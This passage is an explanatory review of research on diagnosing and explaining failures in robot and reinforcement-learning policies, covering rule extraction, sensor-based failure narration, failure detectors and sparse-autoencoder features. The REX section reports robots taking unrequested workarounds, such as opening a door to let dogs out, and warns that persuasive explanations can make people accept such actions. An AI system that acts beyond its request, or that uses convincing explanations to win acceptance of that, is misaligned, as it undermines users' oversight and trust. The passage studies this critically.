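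Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness in the six Pac-Man levels, and between 5% and 16% did in the five driving tasks. The 5% result, from the standard highway task, is weak evidence because the statistical test used a threshold of 0.05, so up to 5% of sets with no real effect could pass by chance. Randomly generated rules found more weaknesses than LEGIBLE in three of the driving tasks, including merging into traffic (24% against 16%). Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not have suited these tasks, or that the policies had other kinds of faults.

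LEGIBLE then combines the useful rule sets, keeping each one only if it raises the average reward further. The table shows the five driving tasks and one Pac-Man level.

| Task | Original reward | After twice the training | With rules | Gain from rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |
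| Pac-Man, full-size level | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 27% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |

Tappler and colleagues report a gain of up to 273%, but the gain calculated from their average rewards for the fast highway task is 303%. They may have averaged the separate gains of the five trained policies, which can give a different result. The median gain over all 11 tasks is much lower, at 27%, and the gain at the intersection is small enough to be chance. If the final figures come from the same runs that the program used to choose the rules, they will be somewhat too high. Still, the rules did better than doubling the training in every task, so selection alone is unlikely to explain the large gains.

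LEGIBLE can miss a fault when the rule it extracts describes the faulty behaviour itself. From the warehouse robot's runs, for example, it might extract the rule "turn left if the lamp is on the left" and generalise it to "turn right if the lamp is on the right". Enforcing it would do no harm in a warehouse where the lamp is always on the left, so the test would not reveal the fault.

LEGIBLE can also explain a fault it can't repair. Tappler and colleagues noticed that Pac-Man agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. Ghosts are safe to catch only for a short time after the agent eats a capsule. In the smallest level, 78% of the rules from the PPO agents mentioned ghosts, but only 21% mentioned whether a ghost was safe to catch. For the agents trained with Q-learning, the figures were 82% and 60%. This suggests that the PPO agents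 took too little account of whether a ghost was dangerous. But the researchers found that enforcing rules doesn't work well for PPO agents.

Rachum and colleagues cite LEGIBLE as evidence that diagnosis can lead to repair in reinforcement learning, but point out that it has not been compared with other explanation methods. People wrote only the symmetries, and a program tested and selected the rules, so nobody had to understand them. In contrast, Rachum and colleagues describe another study in which non-experts patched a Super Mario agent themselves.

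### What people like and what helps them predict

Tambwekar and Gombolay compared four readable forms of the same policy in an experiment with 231 people and a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Participants watched the car succeed or crash and predicted its next few actions. They then received an explanation of its policy and made predictions again. The explanation was a decision tree, a written description, a modified version of the description, or a short program of if-else statements.

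People rated the written explanations as significantly more usable than the tree (p < 0.05), but the tree was significantly better at helping them predict what the car would do (p < 0.001). The score weighted each prediction by the participant's confidence, so the tree's advantage may partly reflect greater confidence in correct answers. A company that asked its operators which format they preferred could end up with one that helps them less with prediction.

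Participants' experience in computer science and whether they had seen the car crash also significantly affected how they judged or used the explanations. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a similar experiment in which the same policy produced both videos, so a crash changes a person's first impression of the car but not the policy they have to understand.

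The experiment measured prediction, but diagnosis requires more knowledge. Someone with the warehouse robot's tree could predict every turn correctly by checking where the lamp is. To recognise the lamp test as a fault, they would also have to know that the robot is supposed to be looking for the packing table.

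## Explaining robot failures in words

A decision tree can show how a policy generally chooses actions, but when a robot stops, the person beside it usually wants to know why it stopped this time and what to do about it. Several research groups have built systems that answer in a sentence or two. These systems base their answers on camera images, sounds, joint readings and the list of actions the robot has completed, rather than on a network's internal features.

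### What a useful sentence contains

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information helps people with no robotics training diagnose a robot's failures. They simulated a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, carrying objects such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot followed a written plan: drive to the table, find the object in the camera image, work out how to grasp it, and so on. The researchers assumed the plan was sound, so every failure came from something that stopped the robot from carrying it out.

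They arranged the failures in a fault tree with three branches, each of which splits into two causes.

| What failed | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Navigation | The robot has lost track of its position, or its motors are malfunctioning |
| Object detection | The object isn't where the robot is looking, or something hides it |
| Planning the arm's movement | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |

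The tree shows why naming the failed action isn't enough to diagnose the fault. Detection can fail because the object is missing, in which case a person has to find it, or because it is hidden, in which case they only have to uncover it. The navigation faults are internal to the robot and don't show in a recording, but a careful viewer could in principle see the other four faults.

The participants fell into five groups, which received different explanations. These are the versions for a hidden object:

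| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | No explanation |
| Action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Context | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| Action and history | The robot "finished scanning objects at its current location" without finding the one it wanted. |
| Context and history | The sentence above, ending "because the desired object is hidden from view." |

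All participants first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures without explanations and twelve more with the explanations for their group. For each failure, they named the cause and suggested a solution. The researchers measured how much each person's score improved from the first set of failures to the second. They recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who had made no mistakes in the first set, which left 70, or 13 to 15 per group.

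Context significantly helped people name the cause (p = 0.0018). Those who received it improved more than those who received no explanation (p = 0.0012) and more than those who learned only about the robot's actions (p = 0.014). The effect on naming a solution was weaker and not significant overall, although the comparison between context and no explanation was significant (p = 0.007).

The paper also recommends including history, but the evidence for that is weaker. The significant comparisons it reports for history are with people who received no explanation, and about half of the people who received history also received context. These comparisons don't show that history adds anything to an explanation that already names the cause.

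The context explanations also gave the diagnosis. Someone who reads that the object is hidden from view only has to understand the sentence and think of a remedy. The experiment therefore shows that non-experts can use a correct diagnosis when they are given one. Participants only answered questions about recordings, so the experiment didn't test whether they could use a diagnosis to get a robot working again.

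### Letting a network write the sentence

A person can write such a sentence by hand only if they already know the cause, so Das and colleagues trained a network to write the version with context and history. The first part of the network condenses the names of nearby objects into a list of numbers. The second part combines this list with the name of the robot's target object, the distances between the robot, the object and the goal, the robot's speed, and the status of each action (active, completed or failed). It then produces the explanation one word at a time.

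The researchers trained the network on 60 simulated runs in the kitchen, after labelling every moment of failure with the correct explanation. They tested it on 12 runs in a simulated office with different objects and counted an explanation as correct only if it matched the expected one word for word. An average of 81.8% were correct across ten versions of the network. The network had trouble distinguishing an object that was too far away from one that was too close to others. It also sometimes gave the object's distance as the cause when the fault was in the motors.

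In a second study, 41 people saw the office failures with generated explanations, scripted ones or none. Those with generated explanations improved more at naming the cause than those with none (p = 0.0005). The difference for solutions just missed significance (p = 0.060). Generated and scripted explanations did not differ significantly on either measure (p = 0.97 for both).

The paper concludes that the two kinds of explanation are equally effective, but groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a meaningful difference. The team also picked the best of its ten networks by testing them on the same 12 office runs that participants later watched, so participants probably saw fewer wrong explanations than the 81.8% average suggests.

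### The nearest setting that would have worked

A network of this kind can only name causes that somebody has labelled in its training data. *Why did I fail?* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022) presents a method that needs only a record of which attempts succeeded. In its main example, a robot must place one 5 cm cube on another.

1. A simulator runs 20,000 attempts with random values for the upper cube's sideways offset, its forward offset, the height of the drop and the colours of both cubes.
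2. The program divides each measurement into intervals, such as drops from 3.2 to 4.5 cm.
3. An algorithm uses statistical tests to find which variables affect success. The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect.
4. When a real attempt fails, the program looks up its settings in the network. It tries every setting that is one change away, then every setting two changes away, and stops at the first with a high enough predicted chance of success.
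5. The explanation is the difference between that setting and the one that failed.

In the paper's examples, the search stops when

P(success | setting) > 0.8

The random values in step 1 rule out a hidden factor that influences both the setting and the result, so if low drops succeed more often, the height must be responsible. The algorithm found arrows to success from both offsets and the height, but none from the colours.

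Suppose the robot drops the cube from 5 cm, 1.5 cm off centre. The network predicts a 58% chance of success. Lowering the drop by one interval raises this to 91%, so the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high." Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked. The program reports whichever of these changes it tries first, so the cause the supervisor learns about depends on the order in which the program searches the variables.

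Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the network's predictions with 360 attempts by two real robots. The match was about 70%, and it was 72% in a second task, in which a robot dropped a ball into a plate, bowl or glass. In the cube task, the largest errors were for high drops. The real robots began to fail at drop heights of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than the network predicted, so a robot that followed the advice in the example and dropped the cube from 4 cm might fail again. The researchers did not test the suggested corrections or whether people understood the explanations.

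The program finds an explanation without a person, but people have to choose the variables, and in the ball task they also had to set the direction of four arrows by hand. It can't attribute a failure to a variable they left out. If the designer of the warehouse robot had varied the position of the blue lamp in simulation, the network could have shown that the lamp affects success. Even a correct explanation may not identify the fault. A technician who reads "too far to the left" can't tell whether the cause is a badly calibrated camera or a worn motor.

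### From sensor records to a corrected plan

Large language models made it possible to explain failures without a fixed list of causes or variables. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) turns a robot's records into text, uses GPT-4 to explain what went wrong, and then plans a correction, all without human involvement.

REFLECT summarises the run in three layers. The first combines camera images, depth readings, sound and the state of the gripper into a list of objects, their states and their relative positions. The second keeps only the moments when this list changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a subgoal, and describes each in a few lines of text. The third describes only the end of each subgoal, such as putting bread in the toaster.

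For each subgoal in the third layer, the program prompts the language model to judge whether the robot achieved it. If the robot missed one, the program supplies the events up to that moment and prompts the model for the cause. In one example, the robot tried to put a pot on a stove burner at 44 seconds, and the explanation correctly attributes the failure to the robot dropping the pot eight seconds earlier. If the robot achieved every subgoal but still failed the task, the program prompts the model to identify what is wrong with the plan. In another run, for example, the robot put the pot on the fourth burner but turned on the second.

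The language model then writes new steps using the explanation, the original plan, the final state of the scene and the goal. For the burner mistake, the new steps are to turn off the second burner and turn on the fourth. Another model matches each step to the closest action the robot can perform.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 simulated failures. Human judges decided whether each explanation was correct and informative, and the simulator showed whether the robot completed the task after the correction.

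| Version | Execution failures: good explanations | Execution failures: tasks completed | Planning failures: good explanations | Planning failures: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 79% | 84% | 81% |
| No subgoal checks | 47% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Subgoal layer only | 77% | 51% | 72% | 75% |
| No explanation | – | 42% | – | 56% |

The last row is a no-explanation baseline, although the explanations help a program rather than a person. The percentages imply that the robot completed about 80 of the 100 tasks with an explanation and about 50 without one.

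Better explanations did not always lead to better corrections. For execution failures, the version that used only the subgoal layer produced far more good explanations than the version without subgoal checks, yet the robot completed about four fewer tasks with it. That difference is small enough that it may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat a judge's approval of an explanation as evidence that the explanation will help correct the failure.

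The simulator also gave REFLECT perfect information about objects and their states. Performance fell slightly on 30 failures that the team staged with a real arm in a toy kitchen, because the system sometimes misread the scene. Removing the sound lowered performance on execution failures there by about 20 percentage points, since a camera can easily miss a falling object that a microphone picks up.

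A successful correction helps the robot recover from the failure but doesn't change the plan or policy that made it drop the pot. In other work, people correct a policy itself with a single sentence.

### Narration for a person

*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents RONAR, which produces a running commentary for people. Its alert mode reports only what needs the user's attention, its info mode gives a short summary without numbers, and its debug mode includes joint values and part names. On recordings of a mobile robot doing housework, RONAR showed a gain of around 11% over REFLECT in explaining failures.

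In the same paper, 24 people tried to find the time and cause of failures using plain video, video with sensor readings, selected frames, or selected frames with narration. The paper reports that narration made people more efficient at dealing with failures. However, all the failures came from one task, putting a cup in a sink, and faster answers are useful only if they are correct.

Any system that summarises a recording can leave out evidence of what went wrong. With one setting, RONAR kept about 251 of roughly 1,018 frames per run, and these included 74% of the failures. A stricter setting kept 19 frames, which included 62% of the failures. RONAR also ignores objects beyond a certain distance, while REFLECT keeps the objects named in the plan and those spatially related to them. Either filter could remove the blue lamp from the warehouse robot's record. The language model would have to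 explain the wrong turn using what remained, such as the clear aisle on the left.

### Training on labelled failures

Other teams train a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, on failure examples paired with correct answers. One such model, AHA, learned from more than 49,000 pairs of images and questions covering 79 simulated tasks. A program created the failures by altering successful demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper close in the wrong place. Because each alteration determined the correct answer, nobody had to label the failures by hand. AHA explains failures in free text, which other programs can use to revise a plan or write a reward function.

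RoboFAC uses videos with questions and answers about whether a task failed, what kind of error occurred and how to correct it. The errors in the videos include bad grasps and objects in the wrong position or at the wrong angle. Once trained, both models run without a person.

A model trained on data of this kind may learn to recognise how the researchers produced the failures. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) point out in *FailBench* that most benchmarks for robot failures come from a single collection effort, with one robot, one camera arrangement and one way of creating errors. They therefore tested RoboFAC and 12 other models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. Three quarters of the failures had happened naturally.

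### Can the models tell success from failure?

FailBench tests only whether a model can tell if the robot succeeded, not whether it can name the cause of a failure. A model has to get this right before its explanation can be of any use. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes that a model recognises, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

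| Model | Average over 13 sources | Precise assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The average leaves out one source that contains only failures. The best model made errors in about a quarter of cases, and it did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two parts had made contact. The test included only two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, so stronger ones may do better.

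RoboFAC reports an accuracy of 80.6%, but this figure is misleading because 960 of the 1,204 attempts in the test were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. On a balanced sample from the same source, the model recognised all 30 failures but also classified 28 of the 30 successes as failures, giving a balanced accuracy of (30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.53.

All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were tiny. Specialised training improved Guardian's scores on its own two sources, to 0.74 and 0.85, but lowered its average on the other 11 from 0.64 to 0.60.

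Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the written reasoning from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model. When the evidence was unclear, the model tended to classify the attempt as a success. In one of REFLECT's recordings, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. A check in the model's reasoning still described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another case, grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera angle, and the model classified the attempt as a success even though two other views showed them on the table.

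These examples come from an informal inspection, so they don't show how often such errors occur. The reasoning averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so longer reasoning didn't indicate a better answer.

Cropping the recording to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 answers but made 160 others wrong. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a wider trade-off in which cheaper, more readily available judgements generally reveal less about whether the robot did its task. A person's verdict is closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but it is too expensive to collect for every run.

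### When the stated cause is wrong

Suppose the Fetch robot stops because its motors have failed, but the explanation gives the cause as the distance to the milk carton. The supervisor moves the carton closer and nothing happens. She may decide that the explanation was wrong, or assume that the carton is still too far away and move it again. Wrongly reporting success is worse in one respect, because she then has no reason to check the run.

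The damage depends largely on whether she tests the stated cause. Suppose there are six equally likely causes and each takes one check to confirm or rule out. Without an explanation, she needs 3.5 checks on average to find the right one. If an explanation is right 80% of the time, she can check the cause it names first. In the other 20% of cases, she has wasted one check and needs three more on average:

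0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 checks

Even an explanation that named a cause at random would leave her needing the same 3.5 checks as before. But if she accepts the explanation without testing it, she misdiagnoses one failure in five.

Checks are rarely this simple in practice. Moving a carton takes seconds, but retraining a policy can take days, so naming the wrong cause does much more harm when the remedy is slow. Some checks also give misleading results. If a motor fails only now and then, the robot may start again just after she moves the carton, and she will wrongly conclude that moving it fixed the problem. The fault then returns after she has stopped looking for it.

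Explanations may also make people more confident than they should be. In an earlier experiment, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (*Explainable AI for System Failures*, 2020) asked 45 people to rate how confident they were in identifying the failed action and how hard it was to find a solution. Every type of explanation raised confidence and made the task seem easier, even the type that named only the failed action. But people who were told only the failed action chose the right solution significantly less often than people who were also told the cause. All the explanations were true, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to false ones. The later study of generated explanations included some false ones, but its results don't separate the answers people gave after reading those from the rest.

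### Explanations that come with a workaround

Some robots could respond to a problem by doing something else and explaining why. *REX* (Lee, Praveena and Mutlu, 2024) studied how people react to this. In one of its stories, a user asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else in the household is painting the counter, so the robot puts them on the table. The paper calls this a repair, but it is closer to a workaround, since it deals with one request and leaves the source of the conflict in place.

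In an online study, 162 people each read one of six such stories in four versions and rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with it. They also wrote about whether its action was appropriate and whether the explanation helped. The researchers sorted these answers as follows.

| Version | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing and gives no explanation | 25% | 14% |
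| Workaround, with the type of conflict | 48% | 58% |
| Workaround, with the reason for the conflict | 68% | 83% |
| Workaround, with the reasons for the conflict and the workaround | 77% | 93% |

Trust and satisfaction were significantly higher in the three versions with a workaround, and higher still when the explanation gave reasons. Every version with a workaround also included an explanation, so the study can't separate their effects.

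The last three versions differed only in the explanation, yet the share of answers in which people called the robot's action appropriate rose from 48% to 77%. One participant concluded from an explanation that "the fault was not on the robot." The increase may be a reasonable response to learning why the robot acted, but it also means that a convincing explanation can make people more accepting of the same behaviour, which is a risk if the explanation is false.

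None of these ratings measures diagnosis. Participants read what the conflict was in the stories, so they did not have to find a cause. A supervisor can also trust a robot more without being better at working out what is wrong with it.

Explanations did not make every workaround acceptable. In one story, the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door to let them out, and 65% of participants considered this inappropriate. In a follow-up by Lee and colleagues, 24 people met a physical robot and discussed workarounds that affected safety, privacy or the user's workload. Of the eight who discussed safety, five thought the robot shouldn't attempt a workaround by itself.

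## Tracing failures to features inside robot policies

REFLECT and similar systems explain a failure from what a robot's cameras, microphones and joint sensors recorded, but a recording can fit more than one cause. Suppose an arm reaching for a bowl closes its gripper a few centimetres short. The policy may have estimated that the bowl was closer than it was, or it may have located the bowl correctly and closed the gripper too early. These errors look the same on video but need different fixes. A developer who blames the distance estimate would check the camera or add training images with bowls at other distances, while one who blames the timing would look for demonstrations in which the operator closed the gripper too soon.

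Researchers might be able to tell the two causes apart by examining the policy's internal activity. A VLA processes each image and instruction in many layers, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. Researchers have used these numbers to detect failures and, more recently, to look for their causes. This requires access to the policy's internals.

### One score for every kind of failure

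Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, train a small network to read the activity of a VLA's last layer while the robot works and turn it into a failure score. In one version, the score at step t is

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the VLA's internal activity at each step, g is the small network, and σ maps its output to a number between 0 and 1. The score grows fastest when the activity resembles that of failed runs. Training requires only a success or failure label for each recorded run.

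The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that changes during the run. Gu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of successful runs to limit false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%. The limit holds only if new runs resemble those runs. On tasks that were new to the detector, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of the five test settings.

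A common measure for such detectors is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On unseen tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78, and the best other method tested averaged 0.74. On a real Franka arm, no method scored above 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

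Even an accurate score doesn't identify the cause of a failure, since a run where the arm freezes can get the same score as one where a cup slips out of the gripper. In one VLA, activity from failed runs of different tasks gathered in a single region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". But that policy mostly failed in one way, with unstable movements that carried the arm out of view, so the zone may reflect only this symptom.

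Later detectors have improved on SAFE in other respects. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object that SAFE treats every step of a failed run as a failure, although a robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when placing it in a bowl. They train their detector to keep its failure score low until something goes wrong, and its alarms come close to when people marked the failure as starting. A supervisor can use the alarms to find where in the recording to look.

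*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images to estimate how risky the situation will be after the policy's next movements. On simulated OpenVLA runs, its monitor had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 69% for the better version of SAFE, but with π0 the two performed about equally. Neither of these newer detectors identifies the cause of a failure.

### Separating the activity into features

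*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a failure detector meant to explain its alarms. It draws on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute.

The numbers in a layer are hard to interpret one by one, because each of them usually helps to represent many different things. MIND therefore uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activity as a few active features out of many. Each feature i has a direction uᵢ and a strength αᵢ, which is 0 when the feature is off. Together the active features approximate the original activity x:

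x̂ = b + Σᵢ αᵢuᵢ

where b is a constant. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ

The first term is the error of the approximation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If λ is 0.5, an approximation with an error of 1 and a total strength of 9 gives a sum of 5.5, while one with an error of 2 and a total strength of 4 gives a sum of 4. Training favours the second approximation because its sum is lower, although it is less exact.

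Ahmed and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on one layer of OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion parameters. The autoencoder processes the layer's activity one token at a time, as 4,096 numbers, and about 50 features are on for each token. A token is a unit of the policy's data, such as a small square of the camera image, a word of the instruction, or part of the movement the policy is preparing. In one group of tasks, the features missed 22% of the variation in the activity when the robot began from new starting positions, and MIND can't find a cause of failure that lies in the missing part.

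### Giving each feature a name

A feature is initially a direction with no assigned meaning. Before looking at any features, Ahmed and colleagues fixed a list of concepts that describe either the current state, such as "bowl grasped", or the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator determines whether each concept is true in each frame.

MIND then compares the frames in which a feature fires with those in which a concept is true. Precision is the share of the feature's firings for which the concept is true, and recall is the share of the concept's frames in which the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires in 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 188 of them. The feature's precision for "gripper closing next" is 94%. If the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames in total, the feature's recall is 18.8%.

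MIND names a feature after a concept only if the feature detects it with at least 90% precision and at least 5% recall, and fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, MIND picks the one with the highest recall. The name must then pass the same test on runs not used to choose it. For OpenVLA, these runs included new starting positions and a new task. Some names passed, whereas the layer's raw values, individual neurons and random directions produced none.

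Because MIND's recall requirement is low, a feature can keep its name even if it is off in 95% of the frames where its concept is true. A feature staying off is therefore weak evidence that the policy did not represent the concept, yet MIND reports this whenever the feature never comes on. On the physical robot, a simple classifier could recover every tested concept from the policy's full activity, including concepts for which MIND had no named feature.

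The precision requirement causes a different problem in the bowl example. If the policy wrongly estimates that the bowl is within reach, a feature that tracks this estimate will be on while the gripper is still too far away. MIND checks feature names against the true positions, so every such frame lowers the feature's precision. The feature can therefore lose its name, even though it would be the best evidence that the policy misjudged a position. MIND can more easily detect that the gripper is about to close while "gripper near bowl" is off, which it reports as an early decision to close.

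### Clamping a feature to test its effect

Precision and recall can show that a feature accompanies a concept, but the policy may not use that feature. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues clamp the feature, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength while the simulated robot runs. If clamping the feature named "arm moving up next" makes the arm rise, the feature affects the movement as its name suggests.

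In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of the 14 motions tested. For these 12, the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features or random directions just as strongly never raised it by more than 8 percentage points.

In π0.5, a successor to π0, clamping had the opposite effect. When the researchers clamped the feature named for +x movement, the share of steps moving in +x fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they clamped random features. They attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its actions, because directions they found with labelled examples also pushed against the movements they predicted. The feature's name still correctly predicts the coming movement, but a developer who strengthened the feature to get more +x movement would get less.

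Ahmed and colleagues clamped only movement features, and only in simulation. They have no similar evidence that either policy uses state features such as "gripper near bowl". Testing on hardware is possible. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) had already changed a physical robot's behaviour through directions in its policy's activity that they found without a sparse autoencoder.

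Clamping a feature won't necessarily show that its name is misleading either. In the warehouse where the blue lamp always hung above the packing table, a feature that responds to the lamp would fit the concept "packing table on the left" perfectly. Clamping it would make the robot turn left, which we would expect whether the feature represented the lamp or the table.

### Splitting the alarm into concepts

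MIND records five numbers for each named feature at every step: whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent periods of different lengths, and how often it has switched on or off. The failure score is a weighted sum of all these numbers:

s = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ

where zⱼ is one of the numbers, wⱼ is its weight and w₀ is a constant. To learn the weights, MIND compares frames from successful runs with frames recorded after a failure began. It sets the threshold so that about 5% of the successful training runs would cause a false alarm, and it raises an alarm when the score stays above the threshold for three frames in a row.

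If s̄ is the score of an average successful frame and z̄ⱼ the average of each number over those frames, then

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Suppose MIND has only four features and records one number for each, the share of recent frames in which the feature was on.

| Concept | Average in successful runs | Now | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closing next | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | +2.0 |
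| Bowl grasped | 0.5 | 0 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Gripper near bowl | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1 | +0.2 |
| Arm moving down next | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 3.6, so if the average successful frame scores −2, the current score is 1.6. That would trigger an alarm if the threshold were 1. The main reasons for the alarm are that the policy keeps preparing to close the gripper and that "bowl grasped" has stayed off.

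The score splits exactly into feature contributions because it is a weighted sum, but these contributions explain the alarm, not the policy. The alarm is a separate model that has learned which patterns accompany failures, including patterns that result from them. In the table, "bowl grasped" is off because the grasp failed, so its contribution of 1.5 reflects a consequence of the fault. It would also contribute 1.5 at the start of a normal run, before the robot reaches the bowl, because contributions are measured against an average over all stages of successful runs.

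In one real OpenVLA run, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The decision to close the gripper accounted for 30% of the evidence and a forward movement for 13%. The largest share, 32%, came from features that are active in every ordinary frame but were inactive here, which gives a supervisor little to investigate.

A language model then turns the record into a short note. It receives only text from the monitor, including the instruction, when each concept was on, and which concepts contributed most to the alarm. For this run, the note correctly described how the policy "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting grasp.

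### Detection in simulation and on a robot

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the named features lose useful information by comparing their monitor with one that reads the full activity. The table shows each monitor's AUROC, followed in brackets by the share of successful runs that caused false alarms. The OpenVLA and simulated π0.5 runs use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks with household objects.

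| Policy and tasks | Full activity | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, physical robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

In these simulated tasks, the named features worked about as well as the full activity. The difference in false alarms for π0.5 is small, about three successful runs against five, out of 88. The 0.991 comes from a tree-based monitor, whose score does not split exactly into concepts as the weighted sum above does. So the best-known result for π0.5 doesn't show how well the explainable alarm works on that policy.

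Detection on the physical robot was much weaker. The stove task was to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and the cup task was to stack two cups inside a third. Each task had only 8 successes and 11 or 14 failures, too few to show that the main monitors did better than guessing. For the stove, the 95% interval for the named features runs from 0.44 to 0.95. Another version reached 0.84 and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm, but the team reported it as the best of several versions, so the figure is somewhat optimistic.

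Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. The operator stopped a failing robot about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in failed runs show the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. To check whether the small number of runs was the problem, they trained the monitor on equally few OpenVLA runs and still got a median AUROC of 0.86 to 1.00. This supports their explanation, although the simulated runs also differ from the real ones in other ways. If it is correct, stopping a robot as soon as it goes wrong leaves the monitor less to learn from.

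### How often the diagnosis is right

The notes mostly matched the monitor's record. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement agreed with that record. But the notes often gave the wrong type of failure, and a simple rule applied to the same record did about as well.

| Failures | Note gave the right type | Simple rule did |
|---|---|---|
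| OpenVLA, simulated | 15 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| π0.5, simulated | 33% | 36% |
| π0.5, physical robot, stove | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The language model was given the rule's answer for OpenVLA and kept it in 41 of the 48 cases, so the two results are not independent. In the stove task, the robot's hand hid the lid in 3 of the 11 failures, leaving 8 to score. The note was right for 3 of those 8 with a shortened record, but for only 1 with the full record. In the cup task, it gave the right type for 4 of 10 failures but described only one or two of the 8 successful runs as normal.

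The main error in the notes for the stove was confusing failures to grasp the lid with failures to place it. This happened because features for holding the lid fired briefly in runs where the robot never held it. A person watching the video could often see the difference without help. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the named concepts cover too few stages of a task to separate the types of failure, and they plan to add more concepts.

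These scores also don't test the distinction that motivated MIND, because the simulator can check whether the robot grasped the bowl, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. To test that, researchers would have to create failures with known internal causes, for instance by shifting the camera image in some runs and training another policy on demonstrations with early grasps. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports such a test, or any test of whether supervisors diagnose failures better with the notes. MIND also doesn't change the policy after an alarm.

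### General features or memorised episodes?

A note about closing too early depends on features that mean the same thing from one run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that few features do. They classed a feature as general if it fires on the same kind of event, such as grasping an object, in many runs, and as memorised if it is specific to one run, scene or narrow version of a task. At the layers they highlight, 98.4% of features were memorised in a π0.5 model trained on LIBERO, 99.5% in OpenVLA, and 94.9% in a π0.5 model trained on DROID, a more varied collection of robot recordings.

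Memorised features can still be interpretable. The researchers inspected 120 randomly chosen features, some memorised and some general, and matched 95 of them to a recognisable event or scene. They also steered the robot with two general features. Strengthening one that normally activates just before a grasp made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. Strengthening the other, which is active while the robot carries something, made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

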